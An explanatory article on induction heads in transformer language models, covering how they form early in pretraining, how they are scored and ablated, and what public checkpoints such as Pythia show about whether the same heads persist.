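# When induction heads form during language-model pretraining, and whether the same heads keep the job

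## Induction heads and how training checkpoints reveal them

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network used in almost all current language models. It helps the network continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B will be the next token (a word or a piece of one). Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described these heads in 2021, and in 2022 they reported that the heads appear during one short stretch early in training, in models of every size above a single layer. Their evidence came from checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at successive points in training. Other organisations have since released checkpoints from full training runs, so anyone can now score each head at early and late stages and check whether the heads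 that first did the copying still do it at the end.

### How two heads complete a pattern

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and, at every position, produces a score called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability of coming next. Training lowers the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that actually followed. Between input and output, the network holds one long vector for each position. The vector begins as an encoding of the token there, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and also introduced the two-head account of induction. Most of a layer's computation handles each position separately, and only attention heads carry information from earlier positions to the current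 one.

An attention head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for every position so far, and it puts the most attention where query and key match best. The attention weights over all positions add up to one. Each position also has a value vector. The head averages these vectors using the attention weights, passes the result through an output matrix and adds it to the current position's vector. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head uses separate learned weights to determine where it attends and what it writes, so the two can vary independently. Several of the measurements below test only one of them.

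In a model with a single attention layer, a head at the second A in "A B ... A" can easily find the first A, since the tokens are the same. But the useful token is B, and B's key contains no information about the A before it, because a key in the first layer depends only on the token at its own position. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models use cruder rules. Their heads amount to tables of particular combinations, in which an earlier token and the current token together raise the probability of a specific next token. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, raising the probability of tokens already in the context regardless of which token had followed which.

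A second layer removes the obstacle. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that helps show the steps: "The cat sat on the mat. The cat".

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and writes a trace of that token into the current position's vector. The position of "sat" now carries a trace of "cat".
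2. In a later layer, the induction head builds its keys partly from those traces. At the second "cat" its query matches the key at "sat", so the attention goes to "sat" and not to the first "cat".
3. The head's values and output matrix copy what it attended to, which raises the logit of "sat".

The same steps then favour "on" after "sat", so the model can repeat the whole phrase. Elhage and colleagues call the second step K-composition, in which the output of one head feeds the keys of another.

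They tested the idea on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. These sequences have no grammar or familiar word pairs, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. Where a token had no earlier occurrence, the heads attended to the first token of the sequence and did nothing. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported an independent check in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. His group replaced a head's attention in two-layer models with an idealised version and measured how much this recovered of the loss difference caused by deleting the head. For the previous-token head, perfect previous-token attention recovered 99 percent. For the induction head, attention to exact "A B ... A" matches, with the first token as the default, recovered about 65 percent, and including matches on two tokens in a row added another 10. Even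 in these small models, the simple account therefore leaves about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

The 2021 models were also very simple, with at most two attention-only layers. An ordinary transformer has dozens of layers and alternates attention with MLP blocks, which are banks of artificial neurons that work on one position at a time. Tracing an induction head through the weights of an ordinary transformer is hard, so researchers who work with larger models mostly identify induction heads by their behavior on test sequences.

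### Scoring heads and scoring models

Olsson and colleagues count a head as an induction head if it does two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It attends to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Heads do both to varying degrees, so researchers have to score each property and choose a cut-off.

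The prefix-matching score measures the first property. For head $h$ in layer $l$, and a random sequence $x$ of $|x|$ tokens shown twice in a row, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give it as

$$\text{PS}^{(h,l)} = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=|x|+1}^{2|x|} \alpha^{(h,l)}\left(x_i,\; x_{i-(|x|-1)}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention that the head pays from the first token in the brackets to the second. Suppose the sequence is "fig owl tin jar", so that the model reads "fig owl tin jar fig owl tin jar". The sum runs over positions 5 to 8, and each of them looks back three places. The attention values here are invented for illustration.

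| Current position | Token | Position that counts | Token there | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | fig | 2 | owl | 0.9 |
| 6 | owl | 3 | tin | 0.8 |
| 7 | tin | 4 | jar | 0.8 |
| 8 | jar | 5 | fig | 0.5 |

The four values add up to 3.0, so the score is 0.75. In the last row, the counted position is the start of the second copy, because that is the token after the first "jar". A head that spread its attention evenly over all the tokens so far would score 0.16 on this toy sequence, which is rather high for a chance level. Aoyama and colleagues normally use 50 tokens, where an even spread scores only about 0.014. Olsson and colleagues use 25 random tokens repeated four times. Their description of the score mentions tokens that "preceded" the earlier occurrence, which is easy to misread, but the equation is unambiguous.

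Logit attribution measures what the head writes. It takes the head's output $x^{h,l}$ and passes it through the output matrix $W_O$ and the final matrix $U$ that turns vectors into logits:

$$(x^{h,l}W_O)\,U$$

The result is the head's contribution to the logit of every token in the vocabulary. The researcher centres these numbers, keeps the positive ones, and compares the contribution to the correct next token with the contributions to the other tokens in the test sequence. Logit attribution covers only the direct path from the head to the output, so it misses any effect the head has through later layers.

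Associative recall ignores individual heads and asks what the whole model predicts. Aoyama and colleagues compute its accuracy on the same doubled sequence:

$$\text{AR} = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=|x|+1}^{2|x|} \mathbb{1}\{f(x_{<i}) = x_i\}$$

Here $f(x_{<i})$ is the model's top prediction from everything before position $i$, and the term is one if the prediction is right and zero if it is wrong. In the example, the model has to predict tokens 5 to 8. It can only guess token 5, since nothing up to position 4 indicates that a repeat is coming. A perfect copier should therefore get about three out of four right, or 49 out of 50 with the longer sequence. A companion measure averages the rank of the correct token among all candidates. Rank can improve well before accuracy does, because accuracy stays at zero even if the model lifts the right token from 50,257th place to second. In a GPT-2-style model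 with 125 million parameters, Aoyama and colleagues saw recall accuracy improve slightly later than the two head scores and the mean rank.

A second model-level measure, the in-context learning score, uses ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues subtract the average loss on the 50th token of a passage from the average loss on the 500th. The score is normally negative, and a lower score means the model gains more from the extra context. It doesn't directly test induction, because the model can also gain from anything else useful in the earlier text, such as its topic or style.

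Two studies from 2026 use another measure, induction selectivity. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) builds 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens in which a random pair A B occurs once amid filler and A returns at the end. Induction selectivity is the attention from the final A to B, divided by a baseline for attention to other positions. Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit if this attention is at least 50 times the baseline, and uses a minimum of 30 times when sorting heads into general types.

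Xu's printed baseline is $1/(T-k)$, with $T$ tokens in the context and $k$ target positions, which comes to 1/255 here. That formula limits selectivity to 255, yet Xu mentions previous-token heads with selectivities in the millions. Such values would be possible if the baseline were the head's own average attention to the other positions, which shrinks as the target receives more. The choice of baseline makes little difference at the cut-off. To reach 50 times the baseline, a head needs about 20 percent of its attention on B under the printed formula and about 16 percent under the alternative, so it can pass with roughly four fifths of its attention elsewhere.

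That is one reason a head can have a selectivity far above the threshold but only a modest prefix-matching score. The tests also use different material. A repeated passage has several matching tokens in a row, while Xu's sequences have only one, so a head that relies on two-token matches, as the heads in Scherlis's models partly did, does better on the repeated passage.

A head can also score high on prefix matching or copying without scoring high on both. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes copy-suppression heads, which attend to earlier words and lower the probability of repeating them. If such a head attends to the old B, it scores on prefix matching but not on copying. The simple copying heads of one-layer models copy without prefix matching.

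A head can pass every test applied to it even when the model as a whole fails. The public model Pythia 1B has three heads above Xu's threshold at the end of training, but its top prediction on those synthetic sequences is right only 4.05 percent of the time. The test is hard because each sequence has only one pair among about 250 random tokens, and many other components affect the same logits.

### Removing heads and comparing sets of heads

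All the head scores describe a pattern of activity. To find out how much the model depends on a head, researchers ablate it by setting its output to zero and measure how much the behaviour deteriorates. Olsson and colleagues distinguish full ablation from pattern-preserving ablation. In full ablation, the rest of the network runs without the head, so every later head may attend differently. In pattern-preserving ablation, they first record all attention patterns in the intact model, then remove the head and hold the later patterns at their recorded values. The choice makes a large difference for a previous-token head. Full ablation removes the previous-token information that the induction head uses to find matches, while pattern-preserving ablation leaves the induction head's attention in place, so the previous-token head may look unimportant.

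Xu fully ablates groups of heads. Deleting any heads does some damage, so as a control Xu also deletes the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Xu bases the claim that a group matters on the difference between the two results.

The Jaccard overlap measures how similar the sets of heads at two checkpoints are. It is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number of distinct heads across the two. If four heads pass the threshold early in training, four pass it at the end, and two of them are the same, there are six distinct heads and the overlap is 2/6, or one third. With sets this small, one head crossing the threshold changes the overlap noticeably.

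Some heads that matter for repeated text are not induction heads. A duplicate-token head, for example, attends from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token. In the fig-and-owl example, it would attend from position 5 to position 1, one position before the induction target, so its prefix-matching score could be zero.

Many heads put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text contains, a pattern called an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head that finds no match still has to attend to something. Elhage and colleagues observed that the value vector at that position tends to be small, so the head writes little when it attends there.

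Given a prompt such as "hot cold, tall short, wet", function-vector heads output a summary of the task that the examples show (giving the opposite), whereas an induction head would look for an earlier "wet". Aoyama and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yin and Steinhardt that credits function-vector heads, rather than induction heads, with learning tasks from a few examples.

### The public checkpoints

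Most checkpoint studies of induction heads use Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI built for this kind of work. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) explains that earlier research on training dynamics had mostly relied on models or checkpoints that were not public. EleutherAI trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on a large English text collection called the Pile and once on a version of it without near-duplicates. Within each version, every model saw the same data in the same order, and the release includes tools to reconstruct the exact batch behind any update. Smaller models have since been added, and *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) gives the suite's range as 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The number of heads to track rises from 48 in the 70-million-parameter model to 128 in the 1-billion-parameter model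 and 1,440 in the largest.

Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints. They comprise the untrained network at step 0, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and after that every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. A step is one update of the weights. Every Pythia model processes 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, or 2,097,152 tokens, so step counts convert directly:

| Pythia step | Tokens seen |
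|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million |
| 64 | 134 million |
| 256 | 537 million |
| 512 | 1.07 billion |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion |
| 10,000 | 21 billion |
| 143,000 | 300 billion |

Published token counts do not always match the number of steps multiplied by the tokens per step. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) lists the Pythia checkpoint at step 64 as having seen 67 million tokens, half the true figure.

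Pythia also suits the question because of how it handles position. Elhage and colleagues mention a second way to build an induction head, by arithmetic on positions, which is available to models that keep position information in the residual stream. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which apply position inside the attention calculation, so it cannot use this method, and the two-head mechanism is the natural one to look for.

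The other public runs are much longer, but their first public checkpoints come later in training. OLMo and OLMoE come from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with about 7 billion parameters, of which it uses about 1 billion for each token. The figures below for these two are from Xu, except the tokens per step, which are calculated by division.

| Model | First public checkpoint after training began | Tokens per step | Tokens in the full run |
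|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | step 1, 2.1 million tokens | 2.1 million | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B (0724 release) | step 1,000, 2 billion tokens | about 2.1 million | 3,048 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | step 5,000, 20 billion tokens | about 4.2 million | 5,117 billion |

Aoyama and colleagues put the first OLMo checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, also at step 1,000. They are writing about the OLMo models in general, and their figure is most likely higher because other releases used larger batches. They left OLMo out of their analysis because they judged that induction heads had probably formed by then. Instead, they trained small models from scratch, with 30 checkpoints in the first billion tokens.

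Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, a gap of about a billion tokens. If a head scores low at step 512 and high at step 1,000, the checkpoints cannot show when in that gap it formed.

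## The 2022 finding of one early transition in models of every size

The idea that induction heads form in a single early burst comes from Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 transformers through training. As the heads appeared, each model with more than one layer became much better at using text from far back in its context. The researchers called this transition the phase change. They also proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They spent most of the paper arguing for this larger claim, but could test it directly only in small models.

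### The models and their checkpoints

Twelve of the models are small, with one to six layers and 12 attention heads per layer. Six of these have MLP blocks, and the other six have only attention. The researchers trained each one for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, for a total of 200 checkpoints per model.

Six "full-scale" models came from a set that Anthropic used for several projects. The parameter counts below exclude embeddings, and the totals in the fourth column are layers multiplied by heads.

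| Layers | Parameters | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 million | 8 | 32 | 15 |
| 6 | 42 million | 12 | 72 | 15 |
| 10 | 200 million | 20 | 200 | 15 |
| 16 | 810 million | 32 | 512 | 15 |
| 24 | 2.7 billion | 48 | 1,152 | 15 |
| 40 | 13 billion | 40 | 1,600 | 14 |

The rest are copies of the small models trained only on internet books, a few models with a modified attention mechanism, and their unmodified controls. Each model had one training run.

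Four of the full-scale models in the 2022 study have more than 100 million parameters. The researchers' claim extended to models with more than a billion, although they had few checkpoints at that size. They identified heads from their attention and output and tested them by ablation. Xu wrongly describes the study as covering only models of up to 100 million parameters and as using a method similar to integrated gradients, which traces a prediction back to its inputs.

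The full-scale models have checkpoints at steps that double from 32 to 131,072, plus one or two at the end. Step 2,048 corresponds to 2.15 billion tokens, and the next two checkpoints in the four smaller full-scale models are at about 4.3 and 8.6 billion. The two largest models switched to bigger batches at some point after step 2,048, so their later checkpoints may be even further apart in tokens. Olsson and colleagues put the transition at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A full-scale model has at most one checkpoint in that range, while a small model has about 50. Researchers can therefore tell that several things changed in the large models between the same two or three checkpoints, but not which changed first or how abruptly.

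At each checkpoint, the researchers gave every head a prefix-matching score, averaged over ten test sequences. Their plots of heads over training show only this score, not whether the heads copy. This matters slightly in models with more than 16 layers, where a few heads match prefixes well but lower the probability of the token they attend to. In the small attention-only models, the researchers also used the weights to measure how strongly a head's keys match the current token to information written by earlier previous-token heads. This measure agreed well with the prefix-matching score.

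The induction heads formed at different depths in different models. In the attention-only models, they formed in the last layer. In the five- and six-layer models with MLPs, most formed in the second-to-last layer. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most were in the first half of the network.

### The jump in in-context learning

Before the transition, the loss on the 500th token of a passage is less than 0.15 nats below the loss on the 50th. Afterwards it is about 0.4 nats below, and the gap stays at that size for the rest of training. A nat is the unit of loss when the calculation uses natural logarithms. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times ($e^{0.4}$) as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, while a gap of 0.15 nats means about 1.16 times as much. The authors estimate that more than 75 percent of the final gap forms during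 the transition.

Positions 50 and 500 are arbitrary, so Olsson and colleagues also plotted how quickly the loss falls across the whole passage. Before the transition, the loss mostly stops falling at around the 50th token. Afterwards, it keeps falling well past that point, so the jump does not depend on the two positions they picked.

The one-layer models are the exception. They never develop induction heads, never gain much from distant context, and lack the small bump that appears in the deeper models' loss curves at the transition. This fits the two-head mechanism, but one-layer models differ from deeper ones in many other ways, and the paper treats the comparison as fairly weak evidence.

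For a broader view of each model's behaviour, the researchers recorded its loss on the same 10,000 tokens at every checkpoint and reduced each list of losses to a point in two dimensions, so that each model traces a path as it trains. The paths of the deeper models turn sharply at the transition, while the path of the one-layer model does not. The researchers chose the window shown on their plots by looking at how quickly the in-context learning score was changing, so that score is bound to line up with it. The main finding is that the change in the heads' scores, the bump in the loss and the turn in the path also occur in that window.

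"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" compares a model's predictions before and after the transition on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. The model became much better at predicting the "leys" in "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A rule that copies whatever followed a word's last occurrence should produce this mistake. The paper presents the passage only as an illustration.

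After the transition, the in-context learning score is nearly the same in all the models, from two layers to 13 billion parameters. This is surprising because larger models predict text better at every position. Olsson and colleagues found that larger models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of the context. After that, large and small models reduce their loss by roughly the same amount. One possible reason is that a large model has already learned more and can identify the kind of text from a few words. Olsson and colleagues suspect that the later gain of 0.4 nats is harder for a large model because it starts from a lower loss.

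The same reasoning applies to a single model over time. Its loss on the 50th token keeps falling long after the transition, so if the gap stays at 0.4 nats, its loss on the 500th token must be falling by the same amount. A flat score can't show whether the same heads produce this continued improvement at late positions. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" raises this as a reason for caution and describes the close balance between the two improvements as puzzling.

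### Two windows in the same paper

Later papers cite the window as 1 to 3, 2 to 5 or 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Much of the confusion comes from the 2022 paper, which contains two ranges. In their main argument, Olsson and colleagues give roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which they say is perhaps 1 to 2 percent of the way through training for large models. In their description of the small models, they give approximately 1 to 3 billion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, repeats the 2.5 to 5 billion range. Aoyama and colleagues give 64 million to 3 billion tokens, citing the 2022 paper together with a later study. The web version of the 2022 paper has "13 billion" for the small models, which must be "1–3" with the dash missing, since training stopped at about 10 billion.

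For the small models, 1 to 3 billion tokens is the better figure, because the paper gives it for those models specifically and their checkpoints are close enough together to support it. The range of 2.5 to 5 billion roughly describes the whole collection. It can hardly be more precise for the full-scale models, which have checkpoints at about 2.15, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. "Early" also refers to different fractions of training in the two groups. One to three billion tokens is 10 to 30 percent of a small model's training, whereas the paper's figure of 1 to 2 percent implies a run of about 250 billion tokens for the large models.

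Olsson and colleagues considered whether the training schedule could have caused the transition, and concluded that no scheduled change lined up with it. This is convincing for weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, because they reduced it in the small models at about 5 billion tokens, well after the transition. It is less convincing for the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. In the small models, the learning rate rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, so this warm-up ended inside the transition window of 1 to 3 billion tokens. They acknowledge the overlap but report no run with a different warm-up, so the warm-up could still have affected when the transition happened.

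All models trained on a given dataset also saw the same examples in the same order, so the 34 models are not 34 independent tests of the timing. The runs on internet books partly address this, because the small models went through the transition in the same way on different text. But each model was trained only once, so the study can't show how much the timing varies by chance.

### Moving the transition with smeared keys

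Several things that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also tried to move the transition by changing the architecture. They built the previous-token step into the attention calculation by letting each head mix the key at one position with the key at the position before it:

$$\tilde{k}^h_j = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right)k^h_{j-1}$$

Here $k^h_j$ is the ordinary key of head $h$ at position $j$, and $\tilde{k}^h_j$ is the "smeared" key that the head uses instead. Each head learns its own number $\alpha^h$, which the function $\sigma$ turns into a fraction between 0 and 1. The head uses only the ordinary key when this fraction is 1 and only the key from the previous position when it is 0.

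In the earlier example, "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the smeared key at "sat" can include information about "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", a single head can match it to that key, attend to "sat" and copy it, without relying on another layer. The change allows this but doesn't require it, because a head can learn not to smear its keys.

If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the transition, which ordinary one-layer models never do. Deeper models might go through it sooner, because they no longer have to learn two heads that work together. If induction heads are only one of several major sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

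The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the transition, unlike its ordinary control. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than its control. The paper also reports an earlier transition in larger models, but according to its description of the experiment, it presents only one- and two-layer versions of these models, so the result for deeper models is best treated as an extrapolation.

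Barez and colleagues explain well why the experiment matters. Removing a head from a finished model shows that the model needs it at that point in training, but not that the ability arose because the head formed. The smeared keys change when the mechanism can form, and the timing of the ability shifts with it, which is much closer to a test of cause and effect.

However, the change gives every head access to pairs of neighbouring tokens, so it makes any mechanism that uses such pairs easier to learn, not just induction. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning. They accept that larger models may also use other mechanisms, and that the mechanism could change later in training.

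### Removing heads from the small models

The ablations are the most direct evidence in the study. The researchers removed heads from the small models one at a time, at successive checkpoints, and measured the effect on 10,000 passages. They made more than 50,000 such removals in total. Their main results use pattern-preserving ablation, which understates the role of previous-token heads.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" looks first at how removing each attention head changed the in-context learning score. In the small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads.

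They also asked whether removing a head undid the transition. Let $v$ be a list of 10,000 numbers, each giving the change in loss on one token from the start of the transition to its end. Let $d_h$ be the list of changes in loss on the same tokens when head $h$ is missing. The measure is

$$s_h = \frac{d_h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

which multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the length of $v$. Suppose that the loss on the "leys" of "Dursleys" fell during the transition and rises again without the head. Its entry in $v$ is negative and its entry in $d_h$ is positive, so the product is negative. The total is negative if a removal mostly reverses what the transition did, and induction heads had negative totals.

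Removing most of the other heads *increased* in-context learning by this measure. The paper suggests that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge or from the earlier text. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, the model relies more on the earlier text, and the gap between early and late positions grows even though the model is worse.

The results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. Removing a head changes the input to later MLP neurons and may disrupt them, even if the head had no real part in in-context learning. Two heads may also do the same job, so that removing either one alone has little effect and both look unimportant. In the four-layer model with MLPs, the effect on in-context learning was much less concentrated in particular heads than in the other models. In the six-layer one, removing a certain induction head had the opposite effect on the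 score from removing the others, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They conclude that small models without MLPs owe most of their in-context learning to induction heads. For small models with MLPs, they call the evidence only suggestive.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations of the full-scale models. A larger model has more heads to remove, and each test takes more compute, so the compute needed for a full set of ablations grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 1.33. It increases about 10,000 times between 13 million and 13 billion parameters.

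### How the authors graded their evidence

Olsson and colleagues graded each line of evidence separately for small and large models. They also separated the claim that induction heads contribute *some* in-context learning from the claim that they contribute most of it. These are their grades for the stronger claim, with a dash where they gave none:

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
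|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
| Examples of abstract copying | – | – | Plausibility |
| Analysis of the mechanism | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Similarity between small and large models | – | – | Analogy |
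| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The overall grade for each column is the highest grade in it. For large models, that grade is based entirely on induction heads and in-context learning appearing together, observed at only 14 or 15 checkpoints per model. "Medium" looks generous to me for a claim about the majority of in-context learning, although the paper acknowledges this weakness.

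They also describe a good alternative explanation. The transition might be the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers in general. Many kinds of combined heads, including induction heads, would then form at the same time. A large model has room for many more such combinations than a small one, so above some size the other combinations could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do, and every curve in the study could still look the same.

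The examples of abstract copying come from the 13-billion-parameter model. One head repeats random sequences in the usual way, and also attends to the matching word when the model reads a sentence in English, French and German. Another head works on lists in which each line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number that labels the type of pair. It puts about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. These heads clearly do more than copy exact repetitions, but a few examples aren't enough to tell how much of the model's in-context learning depends on such heads.

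In the 2022 paper, "in-context learning" also covers any drop in loss on tokens later in the text. Many other researchers use the term only for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, and later work has cast doubt on whether induction heads drive this kind of learning.

### Whether the same heads stay in place

Olsson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that in small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning comes from induction heads from the start of the transition, and that this "remains true through the end of training". Later authors have cited the paper as evidence that induction heads persist once they have formed, but its claim is narrower. It concerns induction heads as a group, so it would still hold if some heads stopped being induction heads and others replaced them. It also covers a fairly short period, since these runs ended about 7 billion tokens after the transition.

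For the full-scale models, they reported that the in-context learning score stays constant. The score measures the whole model and can't identify the heads responsible. They considered the case for induction heads as the main source of in-context learning stronger at the transition than at the end of training, because much could change inside a model while the score stays the same.

The 2022 study scored heads at every checkpoint and plotted a separate curve for each one, or for a sample of 100 in the larger models. These data could have shown more about individual heads, but the study did not report how many of the first induction heads still had high scores at the end, or compare the early set with the late one.

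The 2022 paper did report one late change, in a list of unexplained observations. In the six-layer attention-only model, an unusual head developed during the second half of training. It was not an induction head by the paper's tests, but removing it had an effect similar to reversing the transition. So at least one head seems to have started contributing to the behaviour billions of tokens after the induction heads had formed.

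## What the bump in the loss curve looks like in larger runs

The bump in the loss curve is small, and other things can bend the curve at the same point in training, so the bump may not reliably show when induction heads form. If it did, researchers could date their formation in almost any model, because every training run records its loss, whereas scoring heads requires saved weights.

### The shape of the bump

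A typical loss curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out. If $L(t)$ is the loss after $t$ tokens, the slope $L'(t)$ is negative and moves steadily towards zero, so $L''(t)$ is positive and the curve is convex. During the bump, the loss keeps falling, but it falls faster for a while and then slows down again. Olsson and colleagues report that the bump is the only place in training where the curve is not convex. In their small models, it is also where the curves of the deeper models first separate from that of the one-layer model.

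"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes the bump as small and shows it on plotted curves. The in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, gives a rough idea of the bump's size. It improves by about a quarter of a nat during the transition. The models read passages of up to 8,192 tokens, so most positions come after the 500th, and the average loss should fall by roughly a quarter of a nat more than the loss at the 50th token. The small models make this gain over about 2 billion tokens of training, while their loss is also falling for other reasons.

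A bend in the loss curve is not enough to identify induction heads, because the 2022 curves have other irregularities. Every small model's curve deviated slightly when the researchers reduced weight decay, and one six-layer model had a loss spike that they could not explain.

The bump is harder to see in the full-scale models, partly because most of their plots have a logarithmic horizontal axis. With $u = \ln t$, the curvature on such a plot is

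$$\frac{d^2L}{du^2} = t\,L'(t) + t^2\,L''(t)$$

A falling loss curve that is convex in $t$ can still get steeper when plotted against $\log t$. A simple exponential decay, $L = c + e^{-t/\tau}$, does this until $t$ reaches $\tau$, so steepening on a logarithmic plot is weak evidence of a bump.

The other difficulty is the small number of checkpoints, which Olsson and colleagues say makes the shape of the large models' loss curves harder to judge. In an invented example, suppose the loss falls by 0.30 nats between 1.07 and 2.15 billion tokens and, without a bump, would fall by another 0.25 between 2.15 and 4.3 billion. The loss would then fall at average rates of 0.28 and 0.12 nats per billion tokens. A bump that lowers the loss by an extra 0.15 nats in the second interval raises that interval's rate to 0.19, still below 0.28. The checkpoints would therefore show a convex curve even if the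 extra 0.15 nats came in one sharp drop.

In the 2022 study, researchers also plotted how fast each model's loss fell per unit of $\ln t$ and found that the ranking of model sizes by this rate reversed at the transition. They take the reversal as another sign that the transition is an important turning point. The paper is inconsistent about whether larger or smaller models improved faster beforehand, so only the reversal is safe to cite.

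### Why the average hides a sharp change

The loss curve averages over all tokens, and induction heads help with only some of them. In this illustration, all the numbers are invented:

| Tokens | Share of all tokens | Change in their loss | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable by repetition | 5% | −3 nats | −0.15 nats |
| Repetition suggests the wrong token | 2% | +1 nat | +0.02 nats |
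| All others | 93% | none | none |
| Total | 100% | | −0.13 nats |

A fall of 3 nats means the model gives the correct token about 20 times as much probability as before, but it lowers the average loss by only 0.15 nats, and the tokens that get worse cancel part of that. The average would also change more gradually than the loss on individual tokens if different repetitions became predictable at different times.

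The same calculation shows why any visible bump is notable. If a skill improved the loss by 3 nats on one token in 10,000, the average would fall by 0.0003 nats. Olsson and colleagues make this point about learning to do arithmetic, which they say would have a microscopic effect on the loss curve. A visible bump must come from a change that affects many tokens, and repetition is common enough in ordinary text to produce one.

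The change is easier to see in the loss on individual tokens. When Olsson and colleagues plotted the loss on each of the two Harry Potter tokens over training, one curve rose and the other fell during the transition. Across the whole passage, most of the changes are at tokens that occur several times.

A two-dimensional plot shows each model's path through training, based on its losses on 10,000 individual tokens. The ordinary loss averages over tokens, so two checkpoints can have the same loss but make quite different predictions. The plot's axes, found by principal component analysis, are the two directions in which the individual token losses vary most across all the models and checkpoints. The path would be straight if the same tokens kept improving in the same proportions, so the sharp turn at the transition means that different tokens started to improve.

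The turn in the path is better evidence of a sudden change than the bump, because improvements on some tokens don't cancel out declines on others. But two dimensions leave out a lot, and the plot alone doesn't show which mechanism caused the turn. In the full-scale models, the turn also rests on the same few checkpoints as the other evidence.

### Looking for the bump in Pythia and newer runs

If Pythia models have a bump at the same point as the 2022 models, it should fall between 1 and 5 billion tokens, or roughly steps 480 to 2,400. Only three checkpoints are in that range, at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. Their spacing is almost exactly the same as in the invented example above, so a loss curve drawn from them could easily miss the bump.

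The training logs are more promising, because they record the loss far more often. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to ten per size. Each run has its own random starting weights and arrangement of the training data. All the logs are on Weights & Biases, a website for tracking experiments.

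Random variation between batches shouldn't be a serious problem. If we assume that the average loss on a 2,048-token passage varies by about half a nat between passages, the average over a Pythia batch of 1,024 passages would vary by only about 0.016 nats, so a change of 0.15 nats would stand out.

However, a published close-up of the loss at these steps is hard to find. The only loss plot in *PolyPythias* shows two unusual runs of the 410-million-parameter model, seeds 3 and 4, which both have loss spikes and sudden drops in accuracy. A spike is an upward jump in the loss, so it is a different event from the bump. These two runs are also a poor guide to the other 48.

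Published measurements of the bump are also hard to find for newer open runs such as Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, and none of the studies cited here measures it in a model with more than 13 billion parameters. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) fits an equation to loss curves from OLMo and from BLOOM, another openly released model, but fitting the overall course of a run doesn't test for a small bump near its start.

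The bump has therefore still been reported only at the model sizes in the 2022 study. It is clear in the small models with two to six layers. Olsson and colleagues also report it in the full-scale models, which have up to 13 billion parameters, but those models have too few checkpoints to establish its shape.

### The learning rate rises over the same steps

Even if the Pythia logs show a stretch where the loss falls faster, the training schedule may be partly responsible. Like the small models of 2022, the Pythia models had a learning-rate warm-up, which van der Wal and colleagues say ended at around step 2,000, or 4.2 billion tokens. The learning rate was therefore rising through most of the period in which the bump should appear.

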